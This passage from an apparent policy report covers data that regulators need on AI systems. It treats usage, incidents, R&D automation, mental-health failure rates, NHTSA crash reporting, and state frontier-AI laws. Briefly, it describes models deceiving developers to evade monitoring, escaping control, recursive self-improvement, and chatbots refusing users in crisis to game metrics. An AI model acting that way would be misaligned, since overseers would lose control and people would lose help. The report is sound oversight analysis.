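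Even complete usage data can't show what happens to jobs. Anthropic may know that a customer has automated its invoices, but only the customer knows whether it then dismissed its accounts staff. Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner tried to fill this gap with the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which they introduced on November 5, 2025. Warner's reason was that "Good policy starts with good data," as he said in his office's announcement, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025).

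The bill would put the duty on employers, not AI developers. Every listed company and federal agency would tell the Department of Labor, within 30 days of the end of each quarter, how many people it had

- laid off substantially because AI had replaced their work,
- hired substantially because it had adopted AI,
- left unreplaced, when it decided for the same reason not to fill a post that someone had held in the previous quarter, and
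- begun retraining, or helped to retrain, because of AI.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish the figures and the underlying data within 60 days of the quarter's end. The department would decide by regulation which unlisted companies must report.

The phrase "substantially due to" is the weak point. A company that dismisses 500 people after a bad year in which it also bought AI tools can defend attributing almost any number of those dismissals to AI. Its executives may choose a high number to impress investors with their use of AI, or a low one to avoid bad publicity. The counts also miss jobs that a company never creates. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, junior technical hiring at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%, presumably as a share of all its technical hires. A company can make that change without laying anyone off or leaving an existing post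 empty, so it might not appear in any of the four counts.

The bill sets no penalty for failing to report, and a May 2026 listing on Congress.wiki showed no progress since the bill was introduced. Still, its design shows that someone other than the developer may be the best source of data for a policy question. The Department of Labor could learn more by matching employers' counts with developers' figures on use by industry than from either alone.

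### Effects on users

Usage logs end when the user closes the chat, but much of the harm may come later. If a chatbot tells someone the wrong dose of a medicine, the developer has a record of the answer but not of whether the person took that dose. Stein and colleagues conclude that impacts are usually better studied by observation than through company records, and recommend linking the two. The US Food and Drug Administration, for instance, links population-wide data on a drug's effects with reports from individual doctors, which helps it add warnings or, in extreme cases, withdraw the drug.

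To measure errors that people relied on, a developer could ask a random sample of users a week later what they did with the advice. A developer also has better data on dependence than anyone else, because it can see how long people talk to the chatbot, how late at night, and whether they come back more often over the months. OpenAI's figures on conversations about suicide show that a company can count signs of distress too.

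These records lack a comparison. For example, OpenAI reported that nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder soon paused or ended. If 45% of conversations of that length end within five minutes without a reminder, the reminder does almost nothing, but if only 10% do, it works very well. The company could find out by withholding the reminder from a random group of users for a month, as companies that run online products routinely do to test features. Only the company can run this experiment, because it decides which users see the reminder. A regulator that wants to know whether a design feature causes harm should therefore ask for the results of such experiments, and perhaps for the right to require one.

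Some of the people affected by a system never use it. In O'Reilly's essay, Peter Norvig of Stanford gives the example of software that advises judges on bail. The judge is the user, but the decision also affects the accused, the families on both sides and future victims. The developer has, at most, a record of what the judge typed. The court holds any other records, and someone would have to require it to keep them in a form that researchers can link to the software's advice.

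Without data on AI's effects, policy rests on people's fears. When ChatGPT reached schools, parents and teachers expected a surge of cheating. Nicholas cites research from 2023 that found American high school students were cheating no more than before. Those results may not hold for today's much more capable chatbots, which is a reason to collect data on cheating regularly. Fear can also focus attention on the wrong harms, and harms that nobody thought of don't get studied.

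### Incidents and near misses

An incident record should contain what happened and when, which version of the model was involved, which safeguards were running and why they failed, how the incident was discovered, and what the company changed. Developers write most of these records, but an application provider, a victim or a member of the public may notice an incident first. Stein and colleagues mention an ombudsman to whom citizens could report harm from AI. A regulator needs the records to judge which failures will happen again unless someone intervenes. Without them, each company learns only from its own accidents, and Services Australia's experience suggests that a victim may not know it has had one.

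Incident reports are more useful when investigators can trace the cause of the incident. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers or acts, and Stein and colleagues suggest linking the reports to logs of these steps to decide which safeguard to add.

A legislature also has to decide how serious an event must be before a developer has to report it. Anthropic's monitor blocked at least 21,000 agent actions in August 2026, and each was arguably a near miss. Requiring a notice for each would overwhelm an agency. An agency could manage the 50 or so transcripts a week that reach human reviewers, but the company's software would then determine what the regulator sees. A legislature could avoid both problems at modest cost by requiring regular totals of blocked actions, full reports on the cases that people judged serious, and an occasional random sample of the others.

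A regulator would need usage data to interpret incident counts, because they can rise when people use a system more. They can also rise when a company looks harder for incidents. A rising count is therefore poor evidence, by itself, that a system is becoming more dangerous. Reports are also of little use unless someone acts on them. Stein and colleagues cite research finding that hospital incident reporting worked best when it led to standard corrective actions, and that accident investigation sharply cut transport deaths, but only in high-income countries.

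### AI use inside the laboratory

A regulator has reason to know how much AI companies use their models to build the next ones. If AI does a growing share of the research, capabilities may advance too fast for laws, tests and safeguards to keep up. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and builds its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public tests show what a model can do but not how much it speeds up its developer's work, and that measuring the speedup takes evidence from within the companies.

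Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published on September 17, 2026, is an attempt to provide such evidence. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how the company built it. Anthropic drew about 15,000 research and development tasks from its internal records of July 2026, including workplace messages on Slack, and sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail. Its model Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each one for automation.

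The ratings run from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that had listed more than sixty tasks in AI development and rated how far current systems automate each. At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of the work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

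Because this number comes from thousands of internal documents, nobody outside the company could have produced it or checked it from the published account. The border between AL3 and AL4 matters most. At least 64% of the work was at AL3, so a slightly more generous rater who moved one in ten of those tasks up a level would raise the index from 26% to about 32%. If the Claude models consistently rate such borderline tasks too high or too low, the index will be too high or too low as well. A regulator could test for this bias with little effort by having its own staff rate a few hundred of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The bias would affect the trend less than the level, provided that Anthropic keeps the same rating model. If it replaces the rater with each new version of Claude, a rise could come partly from the new rater.

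OpenAI instead reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and that the median researcher used more than $600 a day of computing at customer prices. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. At Anthropic, according to Business Today, the interactive agents that employees direct were working six times as many hours as the employees. These figures don't show that Anthropic is twice as automated, because the same company report found that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person. If the six agent hours per employee hour include waiting, they contain only about 1.2 hours of work. O'Reilly's project had encountered the same lack of a common language.

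METR, an outside group, worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to computing figures, scores for unreleased models, and staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as a year earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty. In informal polls, some employees claimed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. The gap between those claims and METR's estimate is a good reason not to use staff surveys as a substitute for measuring progress.

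Anthropic had the right to redact the report, and METR acknowledged that the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify withholding them from a public authority that can keep them confidential. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies might share some of these measures only with governments or auditors.

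*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, found that evidence on the subject came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" and that the first transparency laws did not focus on it. Anthropic now plans to publish its measures regularly, and OpenAI has gone further by writing that it and other companies "should be required to publicly track" their progress towards recursive self-improvement. If METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, a law that takes two years to pass will come after almost four years' worth of progress at the old speed.

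### The seven categories compared

How sensitive the data is depends on whether competitors, attackers, or people looking for information about a particular user could misuse it. A category of data that is harmless as a monthly total can be dangerous when reported in detail.

| Category | Question it answers | Sensitivity | Do companies publish it voluntarily today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scale and inputs | Which companies do the rules cover, and is a pause real? | High: competitors could learn costs and methods | In part: OpenAI gave percentage changes in computing for one week |
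| Evaluation results | Does the evidence support the developer's conclusion about a model? | High for dangerous capabilities, lower for consumer safety | In part: scores that the company selects |
| Safeguard performance | Do the protections work? | High: attackers could learn what gets through | In part: Anthropic gave blocked and escalated cases, which are not miss rates |
| Usage by task, sector and user group | Which risks are common, and who depends on AI? | Low as totals, high as chat logs | Yes, from Anthropic, by task and region |
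| Effects on users | Does the product harm people, and which people? | Low as rates, very high for individual records | Rarely: OpenAI's estimates of conversations about suicide |
| Incidents and near misses | Which failures will recur? | High until someone has fixed the flaw, lower afterwards | Case by case, sometimes months later |
| AI use inside the laboratory | How fast is development speeding up? | High: competitors could copy the methods | Yes, from Anthropic and OpenAI, by measures that don't match |

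## How a social goal becomes a number that can be checked

Even a regulator that held all seven categories of data would have to turn its goals into numbers before it could check whether companies met them. For example, if the goal is that a chatbot should not worsen a suicidal crisis, someone has to decide which conversations count as a crisis, which replies count as failures, how to count them, how many failures are too many, and what the regulator does when a company exceeds the limit. Different people are best placed to make these choices, and each choice needs its own data. The table shows one way to divide the work, using a made-up limit of 2%.

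| Step | In this example | Who should decide | Data the decision needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A chatbot should not worsen a suicidal crisis | The legislature | Rough estimates of how many users are in crisis, and evidence of harm |
| Event | A reply to a user in crisis that encourages suicide, describes a method, or does not mention where to get help | Clinicians whom the regulator appoints | Real conversations without names, and how often clinicians agree about them |
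| Indicator | The share of crisis conversations that contain such a reply | The regulator's statisticians | A list of the totals that companies already keep |
| Measurement | A classifier finds the crisis conversations, and clinicians grade a random sample | The company, using a method the regulator has approved | The classifier's error rates |
| Threshold | No more than 2% | The legislature, or the regulator after public consultation | Current rates at every large company, and the cost of lowering them |
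| Decision rule | Demand a correction plan if the rate is clearly above 2%, and a larger sample if it is unclear | The regulator | Sample sizes, margins of error and past results |

### Choosing an event and a rate

The word "worsen" in the goal is hard to measure because it compares what happened to a user with what would have happened without the chatbot. A log contains only what the user and the chatbot wrote. A company can test a break reminder by withholding it from a random group, but it can't ethically give people in crisis a worse chatbot as a test. The regulator therefore has to count something visible in the conversation that clinicians believe does harm, and clinicians may be wrong about some of it. If hotline numbers turned out to help very few people, a chatbot could give one every time and meet the standard without serving the goal.

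OpenAI uses a broader event in its October 2025 figures, counting replies that "do not fully comply with desired behavior" under its own written guides. These presumably include both replies that encourage suicide and replies that are merely clumsy. Two chatbots could each fail 2% of the time, one through clumsiness and the other by describing suicide methods, and a single rate would make them look equally safe. A regulator would want a separate rate for severe failures.

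The regulator must also decide whether to count replies, conversations or users. Suppose 1,000 users in crisis have 2,000 conversations in one week and receive 40,000 replies. Forty replies are bad, and they occur in 20 conversations with 15 users. The failure rate is 0.1% of replies, 1% of conversations or 1.5% of users. All three rates are correct, and a company that can choose will probably publish the lowest.

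The denominator matters even more. If the same company has 10 million conversations that week on all subjects, it can report that 20 in 10 million went wrong, or 0.0002%. If students then double the number of conversations by using the chatbot for homework, the rate halves, although nothing has changed for people in crisis. The indicator should therefore divide by crisis conversations only, so someone first has to identify them.

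### Finding crisis conversations with an imperfect classifier

Nobody can read 10 million conversations a week, so a company would use a classifier. The figures it produces depend on its sensitivity (another name for recall) and its specificity, the share of conversations without a crisis that it correctly does not flag.

Suppose 0.1% of conversations involve a crisis, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.5%. In a million conversations, it would flag 900 of the 1,000 crises and 4,995 (0.5%) of the other 999,000 conversations. Only about 15% of those 5,895 flags would be correct. A company that reported the flagged share, 0.59%, as the rate of crises would overstate the rate almost sixfold.

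Anyone who knows the sensitivity and specificity can correct the figure:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that the classifier would raise even if there were no crises, and the denominator corrects for the crises it misses. In the example, this gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895, which is 0.1%.

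The correction fails if the regulator uses the wrong specificity. Suppose the company adjusts the classifier and its specificity drops to 99%, while users behave as before. The flagged share rises to 1.09%. A regulator that still assumes 99.5% will calculate that 0.66% of conversations involve a crisis and conclude that such conversations have become more than six times as common.

| Actual specificity | Flagged share | Share of flags that are right | True rate | Rate the regulator calculates if it assumes 99.5% |
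|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.19% | 47% | 0.1% | −0.35%, which is impossible |
| 99.5% | 0.59% | 15% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 1.09% | 8% | 0.1% | 0.66% |

The table holds sensitivity at 90%, but in practice a company that makes a classifier stricter usually lowers its sensitivity too, which distorts the figure further. The regulator therefore needs validation data with every headline figure, showing how the classifier's judgements compare with those of people who reviewed conversations by hand. It needs a new check whenever the company changes the classifier.

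Validation takes a lot of work when the event is rare. If people hand-check 10,000 ordinary conversations, they can estimate a specificity of 99.5% to within about 0.14 percentage points, a margin larger than the 0.1% rate the regulator is trying to measure. To estimate the true rate to within 0.02 points, they would have to check about 600,000 conversations, which would take 10,000 hours at a minute each.

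Checking the flags takes much less reading. If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged conversations and find that 15% are real crises, they can conclude that the classifier has found crises in about 0.09% of all conversations, give or take 0.013 percentage points. This estimate leaves out the crises that the classifier missed. Those occur in only about one in 10,000 unflagged conversations, so finding them by random sampling takes a great deal of reading.

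False alarms also make the chatbot look safer. Suppose it fails in 10% of crisis conversations. The 5,895 flagged conversations include 900 crises, so there are about 90 failures. If the company divides those failures by all flagged conversations, it reports a failure rate of 1.5% instead of 10%. It has to remove the false alarms before it calculates the rate.

The chatbot probably also responds worse in the crises that the classifier misses. A classifier is most likely to miss a user who only hints at suicide, and the chatbot may well miss the hint too. OpenAI has said that it reroutes sensitive conversations to safer models. If a company used similar software to choose which conversations to reroute and which to measure, it would mostly measure conversations that had gone to the safer model. A regulator should therefore ask for some of the sample to come from unflagged conversations, even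 if few of them turn out to be crises.

### When a sample contains no failures

A company may check a large sample for the worst failures, such as a reply that describes a method, and find none. The true rate could still be above zero. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n cases contains no events, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

The rule comes from the chance that n conversations contain no events, which is (1 − p)^n if each conversation has a probability p of containing one. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 30,000 sampled conversations contain no events, the rate is probably below 0.01%.

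If a chatbot had a million crisis conversations a week, a rate of 0.01% would mean 100 conversations in which it described a method. The company could truthfully report that it checked 30,000 conversations and found none that did. To show that there were probably fewer than ten such conversations a week, it would have to check 300,000 and again find none.

The rule also assumes that the sample is random and that graders recognise every case of the event. If they miss half of the cases, the limit doubles to 0.02%. All 30,000 conversations must also be crisis conversations. If only 15% of the conversations a classifier flags are real crises, reviewers would have to go through about 200,000 flagged conversations to find that many.

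### Setting the threshold and the decision rule

No sample can prove that a company meets a limit of zero, so even for the worst failures the regulator would have to choose some low rate and a sample large enough to detect it. For minor failures, a limit of zero would also push companies to make their chatbots refuse any conversation that resembles a crisis, including conversations with people who are grieving or writing a novel.

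Disagreement among graders also limits how strict a threshold can be. Suppose, for simplicity, that every reply has a right grade and that each clinician independently gets it wrong equally often. An agreement rate of 74%, the middle of the range OpenAI reported for its clinicians, then means that each clinician is wrong about 15% of the time, so a perfect chatbot would score about 85%. Taking the majority vote of three clinicians would raise that score to about 94%, but even a perfect chatbot would still appear to exceed a 2% limit on failures. OpenAI's clinicians were rating difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher. Clinicians are also likely to agree more often about whether a reply described a method than about whether it was supportive enough, which is another reason to begin with the severe failures.

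One way to choose the number is to compare chatbots with people. Trained hotline volunteers could answer the same messages, and clinicians could grade both sets of replies without knowing who wrote them. If volunteers failed 3% of the time, a limit of either 0.1% or 10% for chatbots would be hard to justify. The comparison may be too lenient on chatbots because they reach many more people, or too strict because many users in crisis would otherwise have talked to nobody.

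Companies can argue that they should set the threshold because only they know what is achievable, but statutory access to their data would weaken that argument. They also have an interest in choosing a threshold they already meet. Clinicians can judge whether a reply is dangerous, but their training doesn't tell them how many dangerous replies society should accept in return for a chatbot that will talk to people in distress. With 100,000 crisis conversations a week, a 2% failure limit would allow 2,000 failures and a 0.5% limit would allow 500. If the stricter limit made the chatbot turn away 50,000 people who were only sad, reasonable people would disagree about which limit was better.

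Elected legislators should settle that kind of disagreement, but they are slow, and a number written into a statute in 2026 could be far too lax by 2028. As a workable compromise, the statute could set the goal and the procedure, and the regulator could revise the number every year after publishing the data behind it and taking comments.

The regulator also needs a rule for handling uncertain results. Suppose clinicians grade 1,000 crisis conversations and find 26 failures. The measured rate is 2.6%, above the limit of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8% to 3.8%. The company passes if the regulator has to prove a breach, but fails if the company has to prove compliance. Requiring a larger sample in such cases is fairer to both sides. With 260 failures in 10,000 conversations, the interval would be 2.3% to 2.9%, and the breach would be clear.

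Repeated checks cause false findings too. A company whose true rate was exactly 2% would have about a 2.5% chance each month of appearing clearly above it, and so about a 26% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. Requiring two bad months in a row reduces this chance to below 1%, but gives a company that has become more dangerous an extra month before it is flagged. For severe failures that delay is too long, and a regulator would do better to investigate after a single bad month and impose penalties only after confirming the result.

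### OpenAI's mental health figures

OpenAI's October 2025 post covers parts of this chain for three topics. The reductions in test failures shown in the table are calculated from OpenAI's scores, and the other figures are OpenAI's own.

| Topic | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Score on the test, previous GPT-5 and new GPT-5 | Fall in failures on the test | Fall in failures in real use, as OpenAI estimated it |
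|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 27%, 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 77%, 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50%, 97% | 94% | 80% |

The suicide figures use two definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs, while the share of messages also counts implicit ones. If someone only hints that life isn't worth living, their messages would count towards the message figure but they wouldn't count towards the user figure, so nobody can combine the two to work out how many messages a person in crisis sends. The shares in different rows also can't be added together, because one user can show signs of more than one problem.

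The Australian Psychological Society converted the 0.15% into 1.2 million people a week, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025. The same share of the billion users claimed a year later is 1.5 million, and the extra 300,000 would reflect ChatGPT's growth, not a change in its users' mental health. An outsider can't tell whether the share stayed the same. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and that future measurements might not be directly comparable. Even the company's own staff will find it hard to separate a real change from a change in measurement unless they run the old and new methods side by side for a while.

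OpenAI's post does not give its classifiers' error rates or say whether or how it corrected for false alarms. This omission matters most for the rarest events. If a classifier with the hypothetical error rates above looked for signs of psychosis or mania, which OpenAI put at 0.01% of messages, fewer than 2% of the messages it flagged would contain them. If OpenAI believed that this classifier's specificity was 99.5% when it was 99.49%, the corrected estimate would be twice the true rate.

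The test scores and the estimates from real use also show different amounts of improvement. On psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% on the test but by an estimated 65% in real use. If OpenAI chose its difficult test conversations because the previous model had answered them badly, that model was bound to score low, and any new model would have looked better. The gap may have other causes, such as a difference in what people ask. To find out, a regulator would need to know when and how OpenAI chose the conversations. Until then, it should apply its limit to real use instead of the company's test.

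Later figures are no easier to compare. In the October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. A year later, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI said its newer models had followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The 91%, 95% and 99% figures come from different tests, so the increase does not by itself show steady progress.

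The 99% also refers to single responses. If a chatbot gets each reply right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it has only about a 61% chance of getting every reply right in a conversation with 50 replies. If the failures instead cluster in a few conversations, more conversations would be free of failures, but a few would be very bad. The percentage of correct responses would be 99% in both cases.

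Outside research supports some of OpenAI's claims. The same article mentions researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London, who found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, which found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. But outsiders can't check how many users are in crisis, how many real replies clinicians graded, what the failure rate was before it fell by 65%, or how the classifiers performed. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027. If the report included the starting failure rate and the classifiers' error rates, outsiders could check much more than they can now. But no one can make OpenAI include them without a law or an order, such as the one the FTC sent to chatbot companies in 2025.

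### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, has required incident reports but has lacked the denominator needed to calculate incident rates. In May 2026, its Standing General Order applied to 106 named companies that make or operate vehicles with automated driving. The order covers automated driving systems, such as a robotaxi's, which do all the driving, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control the speed while a human driver supervises.

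NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to report a crash if the system was engaged within 30 seconds of it. The company must report within five days if someone was killed or taken to hospital, an air bag went off, or a pedestrian or cyclist was hit. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle had to be towed, and crashes with less serious property damage go into a monthly report. The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel.

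NHTSA designed these data to help it decide whether to investigate a possible defect, and they were good enough for that. A single detailed report of a car driving into a stationary fire engine may justify an investigation, whatever the crash rate is. NHTSA says the reports on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations.

The data can't show whether one company's vehicles are safer than another's, or than human drivers. When NHTSA first released the data, it warned that nobody could use them to compare manufacturers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, still attempted a comparison for robotaxis and similar vehicles in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers discarded about a quarter of the reports from 2021 to 2024 because the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road, or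 there had been no real crash. They judged that a person would probably have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 to the police.

That left 89 crashes involving vehicles from Waymo (a sister company of Google), 50 from Cruise, 10 from Zoox and 10 from other companies. These counts alone don't show whose vehicles are safer, because ten crashes would be a very high rate over a million miles and a very low one over 20 million. Only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage, so the researchers could calculate a rate only for Waymo. It had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. This was 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million.

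Counting all the raw reports would have given the opposite answer. If Waymo's reports contained the same share of minor incidents as other companies' reports, its rate would be about 5.8 crashes per million miles, and it would appear to crash about 45% more often than human drivers. This is because the order required companies to report scrapes that no human driver would mention to the police, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Comparing every flagged chatbot conversation with the few calls that a human hotline records as serious would be misleading in the same way.

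Waymo supplied the mileage used as the denominator in this calculation, and IIHS had no independent count. Only a large error would change the conclusion, because Waymo's real mileage would have to be about 16 million instead of 50 million for its crash rate to match that of human drivers. Mileage also grows quickly. Waymo puts its total at 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, so its cumulative crash count could have tripled in a year without any change in safety.

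Crash counts for Level 2 systems are also hard to compare across manufacturers, because private owners drive most of these cars and some cars send little data back to the manufacturer. A manufacturer whose cars automatically report an air bag deployment will learn of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. NHTSA warns that the company with better data may therefore report more crashes. Ranking manufacturers by these counts could penalize a company for collecting better data.

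In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for standard monthly mileage by location and one up-to-date record for each crash. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) concluded that reading and coding the written crash accounts by hand, as the researchers had done, is unsustainable as the number of vehicles grows. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA declined to add mileage to its crash-reporting order. It described the order as an early-warning system that was not meant to support "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and argued that mileage would change the focus and burden of the reports. NHTSA can still ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

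The argument that reporting mileage is a burden is fair for carmakers that can't tell how far their customers drive with Level 2 engaged, but weak for robotaxi companies, which own their vehicles and need to know how far each one travels. NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports a year under the order, at two hours each, and twelve monthly mileage totals for each city would add very little to that. The agency's better argument is that it shouldn't collect data for a decision it isn't making. But the public and the states are deciding whether to allow more robotaxis, and the order is their only national source of data.

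NHTSA may be moving towards a system that can track safety over time. It plans to write the order into its regulations, and the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned federal rules has a separate entry on ways to assess automated driving, including metrics to predict and track safety outcomes. A regulator of chatbots can avoid the problem by asking for exposure data from the start. An incident report about a suicidal user should come with the number of crisis conversations in the same month, for the same version of the product, counted by the same method.

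### Gaming the number

Once a number can lead to a fine, companies will try to improve it, and some ways of doing so do nothing for people in crisis. This is Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. It can happen without bad faith, since a team that has to bring a rate below 2% by March will look for the fastest way to do it.

A developer could lower its reported failure rate by changing the denominator. Suppose that 1,000 people each have one long conversation with a chatbot about a crisis, and 20 of those conversations contain one bad reply. The failure rate is 2%. If the product now asks users to start a new chat after every 20 messages, and each long conversation becomes five short ones, then 20 of 5,000 conversations contain a bad reply and the rate falls to 0.4%, even though users received the same replies. A regulator that also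 collected the rate per user would see that it was still 2%.

A company could also have its chatbot answer any mention of suicide with a hotline number and then refuse to continue, and that chatbot would almost never fail the check. Some users would call the hotline. Others would feel rejected or switch to a chatbot with no safeguards, a switch that would not appear in the first company's figures. The regulator could ask how many users leave straight after the chatbot's first reply to a sign of crisis, but a user who leaves to call the hotline looks the same in the log as one who gives up.

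A company could instead give the hotline number to anyone whose messages contain a sad word. Its failure rate would fall, but most people who saw the number wouldn't need it. Pairing the failure rate with the share of ordinary conversations that receive a crisis response would reveal this. A company can easily improve one figure by worsening the other, but it needs a better system to improve both.

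NHTSA's experience shows how the definition of an event can reduce gaming. The agency defined a crash broadly, as any physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, so that companies would have to make few judgement calls. A company's duty to report starts when it hears of a crash from any source, including lawsuits and news reports, even if it has not verified the facts, so it can't delay by claiming that it is still investigating. But it can still choose to build cars that send it less data, and NHTSA does not require it to look for more details. Fear of penalties can also lead companies to report everything, which fills the database with scrapes.

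Changing a definition to stop gaming can also make figures harder to compare over time. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report certain minor crashes unless the damage exceeded $1,000, so later counts will be lower than earlier ones even if the vehicles drive no better. The agency kept the 30-second rule partly to keep trends comparable. A regulator of chatbots could reduce this problem by having companies calculate both the old and new versions of a metric for a few months after each change.

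A company that knows in advance which week the regulator will measure can send more conversations to its best model that week. The regulator can prevent this by choosing a week that has already passed, provided the company has kept its logs and someone independent can access the raw conversations.

A regulator can publish its definition of a failure, its test method and the limit, while keeping the test conversations secret. If it published the conversations, developers would train on them and the scores would rise whether or not the chatbots became safer. If it kept the whole standard secret, companies couldn't know what the law requires of them, and courts would probably object.

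## Reports that developers must file without being asked

A regulator that checks a limit every month needs figures every month, and it can't demand a report on an accident it doesn't know about. A standing reporting duty addresses both problems by requiring companies to file without being asked. The law must specify who reports, what triggers a report, what the report contains, when it is due, who receives it, and what happens to a company that doesn't report or reports falsely. Frontier AI laws differ most in the trigger, and the American ones set it so high that the authorities may rarely receive an incident report.

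### The federal attempt, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 created the first American duty to file such reports. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president survey companies about industries that matter to national defence. Any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to, had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model from theft, and who held the weights. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel such reports.

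In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Every quarter, a company would notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. It would also declare any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

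The rule would have required developers to tell the government about large training runs before they began, which none of the state laws does. Critics challenged its legal basis, arguing that Congress had written the act to mobilise industry for defence, not to supervise a commercial technology. No court had to decide the question, because President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department never finished the rule.

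The states kept part of the federal design but not its quarterly questions about training. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the 10^26 threshold in Illinois's law matches the one in Biden's order.

### What triggers a report

California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its core requirements as substantially the same as those of the California and New York laws.

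All three laws cover anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the original run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning has to report. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a report of any "critical safety incident", and the other two states copied its definition. It means any of these events:

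- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, alters them or steals them, and the result is death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

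A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

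Under this definition, a developer need not report the theft of even the most capable model's weights if nobody gets hurt. The laws also require developers to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But this duty applies only once an event qualifies as a critical safety incident, so in most cases somebody will already have been hurt. Only the clause on deception can require a report before any harm occurs, and a company's lawyers could argue at length about whether a deception showed "materially increased" risk.

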